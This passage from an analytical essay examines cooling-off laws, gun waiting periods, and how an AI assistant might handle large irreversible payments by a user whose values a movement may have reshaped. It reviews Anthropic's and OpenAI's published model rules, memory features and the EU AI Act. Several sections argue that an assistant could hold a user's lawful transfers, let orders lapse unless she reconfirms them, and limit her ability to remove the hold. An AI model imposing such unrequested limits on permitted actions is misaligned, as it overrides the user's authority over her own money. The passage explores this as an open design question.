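Lawmakers first wrote these rules for door-to-door sales. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, traces the American versions to a British law of 1964. Supporters argued that people can't walk out of their own homes to get away from a salesperson, may feel they owe a visitor courtesy, and sometimes sign just to make the salesperson leave.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, lets buyers cancel many sales made at their home or workplace until midnight of the third business day after the sale. They get a full refund and needn't give a reason. According to *Returns*, the European Union's guide for shoppers, people who buy online, by telephone or at the door have 14 days to cancel, counted from delivery for goods and from the agreement for services.

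Both sets of rules have large exceptions. The American rule excludes securities, and the European one excludes goods and services whose prices follow world markets. Without such exceptions, a buyer could wait and then cancel at the seller's expense if the price fell. Both also exclude emergency repairs. Neither would cover Ana's gift to the movement, because she isn't buying anything.

Few American buyers seem to cancel. In 2010, Sovern's assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses, most of them home improvement contractors. Of the 200 that answered questions, 155 gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. More than a third of these said that nobody ever cancelled within three days, and nearly three quarters said that 2 percent or fewer of their customers did. These are sellers' own estimates, and about nine in ten of the businesses called didn't take part. But two surveys that the FTC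 sponsored in 1981 had similar results. In one, of more than 1,400 consumers, no buyer had used the rule. In the other, executives of direct-selling companies estimated that customers cancelled 0.3 percent of contracts within three days.

A European survey of 1,043 consumers in eight countries suggests much heavier use. It was part of a 2020 European Commission evaluation published by the Council of the European Union. Among respondents who had bought a financial service in the previous five years, 20 percent had cancelled one within the withdrawal period. This figure is closer to the American sellers' and executives' estimates than it looks, because it is a share of people, while theirs are shares of contracts. If each person had bought three services and was equally likely to cancel any of them, a cancellation rate of about 7 percent per contract would produce the European result. The 1981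 consumer survey also counted people, so this difference doesn't explain why it found no cancellations.

The right to cancel may be useful even if few buyers use it. Only 28 buyers in the 1981 consumer survey were less than very satisfied, so few had a reason to cancel. Sovern told Marketplace (2024) that sellers may be offering better deals because customers can back out, or the rule may do no good. More than four fifths of the businesses that answered his question about costs said the rule had cost them nothing or very little. In *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies*, Michel and Stenzel (2019) studied buyers who wrongly expect their present tastes to last. In their model, neither a compulsory cooling-off period nor a return policy is always better for consumers.

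Some buyers may not know they can cancel. Among the businesses Sovern surveyed, 53 percent of those that gave only written notice said customers never cancelled, compared with 27 percent of those that also mentioned the right aloud. One seller avoided mentioning it because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". The businesses chose whether to mention the right aloud, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

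Embarrassment may matter too. In the 1981 survey, 27 percent of the less satisfied buyers who did nothing said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson. To use a right to withdraw, a buyer has to disappoint the person who persuaded her. Under a model law that American consumer advocates proposed in 1970, a buyer who signed a contract somewhere other than the seller's premises would have owed nothing unless she later confirmed the purchase in writing. Europe has instead made cancelling easier. Since 19 June, businesses that sell through a website or app have had to let customers withdraw there too, according to ECC-Net's *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026).

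### Waiting before the act

A cooling-off period for an act that can't be undone has to come before the act. The best evidence on such delays comes from American laws that make people wait, typically two to seven days, between buying a handgun and receiving it.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, studied every change in waiting-period laws between 1970 and 2014. They compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change in other states over the same years, adjusting for factors such as poverty, alcohol consumption and background checks. Waiting periods were associated with about 17 percent fewer gun homicides, or 36 fewer a year in an average state. They were also associated with 7 to 11 percent fewer gun suicides, but that result didn't hold when the researchers accounted for each state's own long-term trend.

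The researchers couldn't measure every way in which states that choose to adopt a waiting period may differ from other states, so they separately studied the Brady Act, a federal law that created new waiting periods in 19 states from February 1994 to November 1998. Gun homicides again fell by 17 percent, and gun suicides by 6 percent. Homicides by other means did not change significantly. The Act also required background checks, so attributing the declines to waiting periods depends on separating the effects of the two.

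Later research supports the effect on suicide more firmly than the effect on homicide. In 2020, the research organisation RAND rated the evidence for both as moderate, which meant at least two supporting studies and none that contradicted them, according to The Trace (2020), a news site that covers gun violence. But *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* describes the evidence on homicide as limited. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, a 2024 study of many laws together, attributes the whole reduction in gun homicides to rules on using and storing guns, and none of it to rules on buying and possessing them. That study didn't isolate waiting periods, so it doesn't refute the 17 percent estimate, but it is a reason to treat the estimate with caution.

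ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarizes a 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley, who found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5 percent and all suicides by 2 percent. Guns accounted for 53 percent of American suicides in 2020, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*. If nobody had turned to another method, a 5 percent fall in gun suicides would have lowered the total by about 2.7 percent. The total fell by 2 percent, so most of the people kept from gun suicide do not seem to have died by another method. The laws had the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period.

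### Why devotion outlasts a delay

Luca and colleagues suggest that delays work because anger and suicidal impulses are strong but usually pass. An opportunity to do harm can also pass during a delay, and friends and relatives have time to notice that something is wrong.

This mechanism fits version B of Ana's story, in which she ordered the loan to her acquaintance on Tuesday and regretted it by Friday. If the American three-day rule covered personal loans, she would have until midnight on Friday to cancel, but she would have to face him again and hope he still had the money. If the assistant held the payment for a week, she would only have to tell it not to pay.

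A cooling-off period doesn't fit version C, because Ana's devotion in September is not a passing mood. Rekaiti and Van den Bergh, two economists whom Sovern quotes, say that a cooling-off period works if buyers see risks normally again and the sales techniques have stopped before it ends. Ana goes to suppers four evenings a week, so a 14-day delay would include eight more of them.

### What a delay has to include

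Ana's situation did not change during the week her assistant waited in September. She kept seeing the same people, and at the end the assistant asked her the same question. A delay is more useful if something happens during it that could change the person's answer.

The assistant can suggest that Ana spend two weeks with her sister, away from the people who influenced her, before deciding. It can't order this, and it shouldn't try to isolate her. Her reaction and the movement's would both be informative. A religious order that expects her vocation to last has little to lose from a two-week absence, so if her hosts forbid the visit or telephone her every evening, the assistant learns something about them whatever she decides. Passing this test would prove little, though, because a manipulator who knew about it could let her go and prepare her for it.

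A private talk with an independent third party can also help, and new information often helps most. In the Philipp case, a hold on the first payment would have helped only because the police contacted the bank before the hold would have expired. Ana's assistant could use a delay to find out how the movement recruits people.

The delay must also be hard for Ana to avoid. Gun laws have a weaker effect near state borders, which suggests that people get around a delay when they have a quick alternative. If Ana can open her bank's app and send the money in a minute, the assistant's hold gives her a chance to think but can't protect her from someone sitting beside her.

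### A rule for deciding when to wait

Under reversibility-weighted deference, an assistant obeys readily when an act can be undone and asks for more time or evidence when it can't. The expected gain from waiting is the chance that someone has manipulated the person, times the chance that the delay would reveal it, times the loss the delay would then prevent. Waiting is worthwhile if this gain exceeds the loss the delay would cause.

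Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone has manipulated Ana. If so, an irreversible transfer would cost her 100 units, and a delay would have an even chance of revealing the manipulation. Waiting costs 2 units. The table compares this case with two others.

| | Chance of manipulation | Chance that delay reveals it | Loss prevented | Gain from waiting | Cost of waiting | Wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
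| Irreversible act | 10% | 50% | 100 | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| Act that can be undone at a cost of 10 | 10% | 50% | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | No |
| Irreversible act, manipulator stays in contact | 10% | 5% | 100 | 0.5 | 2 | No |

The transfer is as dangerous in the last case as in the first, but waiting alone does almost nothing to reduce the danger, so the assistant should look for a better delay. If two weeks away and a talk with an independent adviser raised the chance of detection to 40 percent, with a loss of 3 units, the gain would be 4 and waiting would be worthwhile again.

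The second case assumes that someone will undo the act. But a captured Ana might have a right to reclaim her money and never use it. If the chance that anyone will reverse the act in time is only 50%, the expected loss is halfway between 10 and 100, or 55. Waiting then gains 2.75, which is more than it costs. An assistant therefore has to ask both whether the law or the bank allows the act to be reversed and who would reverse it.

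The rule also limits how long a person has to wait, which matters if Ana has legitimately changed. If the first delay reveals nothing, the chance of manipulation falls from 10 percent to about 5.3 percent. A second, equally effective delay would gain about 2.6 and still be worthwhile. A third would gain about 1.4, so the assistant should stop waiting and pay. But if each delay has only a 5 percent chance of revealing manipulation, the first lowers the estimate only to about 9.5 percent. Ana's calm answer after an uneventful week should have done very little to reassure her assistant.

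The rule doesn't require deciding which Ana is the real one, but the size of the loss depends on which Ana's values are used to measure it. The transfer would be a disaster by the values she had in January and no loss at all by those she has in September. One way around this is to count lost options, since both Anas can agree that the money would be gone and that she might want it later. But that already gives some weight to a future Ana whom the present one doesn't expect to become.

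### Small steps

A manipulator can avoid the rule by splitting one irreversible act into many small ones. Suppose Ana sends the 400,000 euros in forty payments of 10,000. Each payment is a loss of 2.5 units, so holding it would gain only 0.125, and an assistant that judged each payment separately would make all forty.

But a delay that exposes manipulation also saves every later payment. Before the first payment, it would gain 5, the same as for the single transfer. After twenty payments it would gain 2.5, and after twenty-four it would gain 2, no more than it would lose. A delay is therefore most useful at the start, when the assistant has the least evidence that the payments form a series. As a compromise, the assistant could hold the next payment once the total reached a tenth of her savings. That would happen after four payments, when a delay would still gain 4.5. People who give steadily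 to a church or charity would also face the hold, but only when they crossed the threshold.

A step that involves no money can still make a later delay less useful. Ana's request that the assistant hold back her daughter's messages until the evening looked harmless, and she could have reversed it at any time. But if losing touch with her daughter and friends lowers the chance of detecting manipulation from 50 percent to 5 percent, the value of a later delay falls from 5 units to 0.5, and the rule should count that loss. The assistant could still respect her wish for quiet afternoons by agreeing to a one-month trial and then asking whether she wanted to continue.

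### When waiting does harm

If a pipe bursts in Ana's kitchen, waiting a week might lose 20 units, far more than the 5 it could gain, so the assistant should pay the plumber right away. Manipulators know this and invent emergencies. The FTC rule partly addresses this by exempting only the repair the customer requested, so she can still cancel anything else the visitor sells her. An assistant could likewise pay for what can't wait and delay other payments. If Ana's hosts say they will lose a building unless she pays by Friday, it could ask the building's owner whether the deadline is real, or offer a refundable deposit.

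Doing nothing can be irreversible too. Suppose Ana buys a course online for 5,000 euros and has 14 days to withdraw. If the assistant waits for her to decide, the purchase becomes final on the fifteenth day. Cancelling would keep more options open, as long as she could buy the course again at the same price. So the assistant should ask her before the deadline whether she wants to keep it, even if she has shown no sign of doubt.

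The case is harder if the religious order can keep a place for Ana only until the end of the month. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that her wish is legitimate, and a 30 percent chance that waiting would lose her the place, which is worth 20 units to her. The expected loss from waiting is then 5.4 units, slightly more than the gain of 5, even without the usual loss from delay. If Ana were 85 and hoped to spend the rest of her life there, she could also never get back the months spent waiting. When neither acting nor waiting can be undone, the rule can only compare the two losses, and the assistant again has to decide whose values determine their size.

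### Building the delay into an assistant

An assistant could correct some weaknesses of consumer law. Buyers forget deadlines, and some consumer associations and national authorities in the European evaluation suggested reminders. An assistant can track the deadline, bring up the subject and submit the cancellation if its principal agrees. For large gifts and loans, it could also reverse the default, as the 1970 proposal would have done for sales, so that an order lapsed unless the principal confirmed it after the delay. Ana could then stop the loan in version B without saying anything to the acquaintance, and in version C she would confirm it.

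The assistant also needs a rule for removing the delay. European buyers can give up their right to cancel some services by agreeing to an immediate start and accepting that they will lose the right once the work is complete. One American business in Sovern's survey told customers they could waive their right so that work could begin. A manipulator would ask Ana to waive her delay too. The assistant could let her lengthen the delay at once but shorten it only after the existing period had run. With a 14-day delay, she couldn't switch it off on the day she ordered a transfer. In the case where she wanted to join a religious order, the rule would hold her up by at most another 14 days.

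That would stop a manipulator who was in a hurry. But the movement could have Ana remove the delay in June, three months before it wanted the money, just as it could have her replace a witness to her directive. So the assistant would have to ask her to discuss any request to remove the delay with someone independent before the change took effect.

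## What current assistants are told to do when a user's wishes change

The companies that build assistants publish rules for some of the decisions Ana's assistant faced. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, published in January 2026. OpenAI sets out how its GPT models should behave in its Model Spec, which it rewrote on 29 October 2026. Both companies give detailed guidance on how an assistant should treat its user, but much less on what to do when somebody else has manipulated that user.

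### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to pay attention to five things when it helps a user: what she wants right now, the goals behind her request, the standards she would expect without mentioning them, her right to make decisions about her own life, and her wellbeing, including her long-term flourishing. Claude has to balance these without a formula for ranking them. If she wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should still try to fix it her way.

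Concern for long-term flourishing could in principle justify refusing Ana's transfer. But Askell and colleagues also tell Claude not to be paternalistic or assume too much about what a user "really" wants. When a legal activity endangers only the user, they think Claude should generally favour her autonomy.

Under the constitution, Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can supply it. The situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills. Her earlier wish then counts against her later request, as it does for Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her fast food. Askell and colleagues don't say what Claude should do if the user later announces that she no longer cares about improving.

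*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that this standard has some practical content. The study examined people who treat chatbots as all-knowing authorities on personal questions, such as whether to leave a job or a partner. This use grew between 2023 and 2026 across 68,000 prompts from public collections. The researchers also showed 52 people an analysis of their own donated chat histories, about 140,000 prompts in all. Many hadn't known how often they used a chatbot this way and were unhappy to find out. So people may, on reflection, reject a habit they never questioned while it was forming. The group was small, though, and its members hadn't been taught to welcome the habit, whereas Ana might look at a chart of her year with the movement and feel proud of it.

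Under the constitution, Claude should therefore defer mostly to Ana's current wishes when she makes a decision about her own money. What she would want on reflection matters for how much she should rely on Claude, and Anthropic's general view of wellbeing affects how strongly Claude argues.

Claude is also told to be more cautious about instructions that unlock unusual behaviour than about instructions that make it more conservative, which might help a user's earlier self. If Ana asked in January for a two-week hold on large gifts, Claude could agree at once, but her request in June to remove the hold would deserve more scrutiny. However, Askell and colleagues illustrate the rule with a message that falsely claims to come from Anthropic or from the business running the app, so the rule seems meant for impostors rather than for a user like Ana, whose own wishes have changed.

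### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a document organized around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, lists them in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* as being faithful to human intent, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, facilitating human agency and acting with care. Mowshowitz also quotes the passage most relevant to Ana.

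In it, OpenAI says that a model that follows instructions only literally, or seeks immediate approval, is least useful in situations its user didn't anticipate. It also says that a model that privately decides what the user "really" wants replaces her judgment with its own. GPT should therefore consider how she might respond to relevant information, to consequences she has overlooked, or to a chance to think more carefully. It can raise these points with her, but it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

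This is a clearer answer than Anthropic's. GPT may consider what an idealized Ana would want when it decides what to tell her, but it follows the actual Ana's instructions. The rule protects the Ana who joined a religious order, because an assistant that wrongly predicted she would regret it could only tell her so. But the assistant also can't stop the captured Ana's transfer, even if its prediction about her is correct.

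OpenAI's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. This case is easy because the anger will pass and the user would probably thank GPT for asking. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach the model what to do in hard cases. His complaint applies to the email example, because Ana's case is hard for a reason the example doesn't cover: she has already thought about her decision and won't regret it for years, if ever.

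The Spec also gives its rules different levels of authority, from root-level rules that bind everyone to user-level rules that a user can explicitly override. The October revision moved the rule about controlling and communicating side effects from the root level to the user level. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the new guidance on supporting human agency as a set of defaults, which suggests that instructions can override them too. If so, Ana could switch off some of the behaviour meant to help her reflect. Christiano's corrigible assistant has the same weakness, since it warns its user only while she wants warnings.

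### Ana's three cases under the two documents

Neither company has published a ruling on a case like Ana's, so the table gives the most natural reading of the texts.

| | Claude under the constitution | GPT under the Spec | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the false bond | Tells her frankly that it can't find the issuer | Tells her the same, as information she lacks | Whether to pay if she refuses to believe it |
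| B: the insistent acquaintance | Notices her distress and asks about it | Asks whether she might regret the loan | How long to wait if she says to pay now |
| C: the movement | Voices concern, then probably pays | Raises the consequences, then pays | Whether the way she came to want this matters |

The documents change little in Version C. Mainly, they give Claude a reason to keep arguing, because the user's long-term flourishing still counts after she has confirmed the order. Careful readers of the constitution could disagree about whether Claude should decline to make the payment and leave her to make it at the bank.

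The documents might have had more effect in the spring. Askell and colleagues list isolating people among things widely seen as corrosive, and ask Claude to encourage genuine connection. When Ana asked for her daughter's messages to wait until the evening, Claude could have complied and asked whether the two had quarrelled. But in January the same guidance would have helped the movement, because an assistant that wanted Ana to have other people in her life would have told her to go to the suppers.

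Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that an assistant will follow it. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI built to measure how closely its models follow the Spec.

### When the manipulator is someone else

Both companies have rules against manipulation by the assistant itself. Anthropic wants Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* barred the assistant from steering users to pursue its own agenda. These rules don't address Ana's case, because someone other than her assistant invited her to supper.

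Both companies also defend against outsiders who try to manipulate the assistant. The February 2025 Spec warned that a third party might mislead the assistant, for example with malicious instructions hidden in a website. The October 2026 version makes "third-party manipulation" a separate risk category, which Mowshowitz takes to mean harmful instructions that come from third parties, rather than manipulation of a user like Ana. Anthropic likewise tells Claude to treat instructions inside an email as information, not commands. If the woman from the choir wrote to Ana's assistant asking for 400,000 euros, it would ignore her. But she persuaded Ana to ask instead, and the assistant is supposed to listen to Ana.

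The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also includes a commitment not to allow the company's models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, and Mowshowitz reports that this and the other top-level principles are unchanged. The movement therefore couldn't legitimately use GPT to plan Ana's conversion. But the commitment doesn't cover what Ana's own assistant should do about suppers that other people planned without its help.

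The remaining provisions are general ones that let an assistant supply missing facts, raise likely regrets and care about wellbeing, whoever caused the problem. They cover version A well and version B reasonably well. For version C, neither company's guidance on wellbeing and reflection tells the assistant to ask how a new value arose, or to trust a sincere confirmation less when the person who stands to gain has spent months shaping that value.

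The Spec perhaps comes closest to addressing this case in its new section on oversight. According to Mowshowitz, GPT must support correction and shutdown, and should flag evidence that oversight has been compromised. A manipulated overseer could count as compromised. But the section concerns people's control over AI, and in Ana's case the assistant could report the problem only to Ana. Anthropic distinguishes more sharply between overseers and users. Claude must not undermine legitimate human oversight, but Askell and colleagues add that this doesn't mean doing whatever an individual user says. Claude obeys Ana out of helpfulness and respect for her autonomy, so Anthropic could change that obedience without making Claude less safe by Anthropic's own definition.

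Companies have some reason to leave this gap open. An assistant told to look for manipulated users would have to judge the friendships, churches and political causes of a very large number of people, without an agreed test for manipulation. Many of the people it flagged would be sincere and would have good reason to resent it. But companies could ask for something narrower, such as checking a large, irreversible gift with someone independent, which doesn't require judging the user's beliefs.

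### Memory as a record of earlier values

Assistants increasingly remember what users have told them. According to Newsroom America, a new part of the Spec explains how GPT should use memories and past conversations to understand what a person intends and prefers. In Mowshowitz's summary, GPT should use context to adapt, but should not overgeneralize from it or let it override the details of a request. GPT would therefore use Ana's old statements about her savings to interpret an ambiguous order, but not to override a clear one.

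An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could still give Ana a much better warning. It can tell her that she said in March of last year, and in four other conversations, that the money was for her old age and her daughter. People find it harder to dismiss their own words than a general remark about prudence.

Some assistants can also look back further than their own conversations. *Rehoboam by Accident* (Zinner, 2026) describes Personal Intelligence, a feature Google introduced in January 2026 that lets people connect its Gemini assistant to their email, photos, YouTube activity and search history. In Google's demonstration, Gemini recommended all-weather tyres to a man after finding his family's road trips in his photos. With such a feature, even an assistant that Ana started using in August could learn from ten years of email who she was before the suppers.

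Old data protects Ana only if the assistant gives it enough weight. Suppose the assistant has a long record and gives each month's evidence 80 percent of the weight of the following month's. By the end of September, nine months after the suppers began, the evidence from before them carries about 13 percent of the total weight. At 95 percent, it would carry about 63 percent. The 95 percent setting is better if Ana has been manipulated, but worse for anyone who has really changed. Zinner worries about the second group, because when an assistant learns from the choices it helps someone make, those choices shape what it offers her next.

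A manipulated user can also change the assistant's record of her values. The simplest way is to keep talking to it, because each new conversation adds evidence for her new values. She can also tell the assistant that she no longer cares about security and that it should stop raising the subject, or she can delete the record. ChatGPT has let users view and erase its saved memories since 2024, and European data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data.

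Those controls exist for good reasons. A woman who has left an abusive husband may not want her assistant to remember how devoted she was to him. An assistant that refused all deletions would be creepy, and in Europe its maker might be breaking the law. It would be better for Ana to give a dated copy of her goals to an old friend in January. The assistant could then delete its own copy whenever she asked, and the friend would still have the other one. Unless she asked for deletion, the assistant could also save corrections as new, dated entries, so that it had a record of how she had changed and not just her latest views.

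### Trusted contacts

A trusted contact is someone a company may call if it is worried about a customer. Since February 2018, FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, has required firms to make reasonable efforts to get a trusted contact's name from each individual customer. The customer can decline, and the contact gains no power over the account. A related rule lets firms temporarily hold payments when they suspect that someone is financially exploiting a customer who is 65 or older or who can't protect her own interests.

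Chatbots first got a similar feature for emergencies. The parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025 can alert parents when a teenager's conversations show signs of possible self-harm. Such an alert depends on a recognizable crisis, and Ana never has one. She is cheerful, sleeps well and has more friends than she did a year ago.

Ana's trigger would have to be an event like the ones in her directive, such as a gift above a set amount. Her contact, a friend, could then call her and hear how she sounds, which an assistant reading her messages can't do as well. But the friend can only talk to her, and Ana might say that the friend has never understood her. She could also replace the friend with the woman from the choir, unless the assistant told the friend first. Telling the friend would breach Ana's privacy if she hadn't agreed to it in advance.

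### The European ban on manipulative AI

The companies wrote their own rules and can change them. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act has prohibited some manipulation outright since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions hold:

- An AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
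- Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
- She takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act's preamble explains that nobody needs to have intended the harm, and that serious damage to a person's financial interests can count.

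The ban doesn't cover Ana's transfer because it doesn't meet the first condition. People changed her values over supper, and the only AI system involved did what she told it. The preamble also makes it hard to blame the assistant's maker for a distortion that came from outside the system, at least if the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it.

Suppose instead that the movement had used a companion chatbot that was affectionate every evening but turned cold whenever she mentioned her old friends. The techniques would probably count as manipulative, and losing 400,000 euros is significant harm by most people's standards. The dispute would be over the second condition. By September Ana has read the complaints and can explain her reasons, so the movement would argue that her decision was fully informed. A regulator could answer that months of learning to treat doubt as selfishness had impaired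 her ability to use the information. The wording allows that answer but doesn't require it, since it refers to informed decisions and not to values.

The ban wouldn't apply if the chatbot changed what Ana cared about but she never acted on it in a harmful way, or if the only result were that she stopped going to the theatre. It therefore doesn't prohibit a slow and sincere change of values in itself, and a regulator has to wait until the person makes a harmful decision or becomes reasonably likely to make one. The preamble does mention harms that accumulate over time, but in a passage about exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation, which a separate ban covers.

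The Act does have one advantage over the law of undue influence. Miss Allcard had to sue for herself, and Ana would never do that while captured. Under the Act, anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the rules can complain to the national authority, so Ana's daughter could complain while Ana was still devoted to the movement. The authority could stop the chatbot and fine the company behind it, but it could not make Ana want her money back, and the fine would not go to her.
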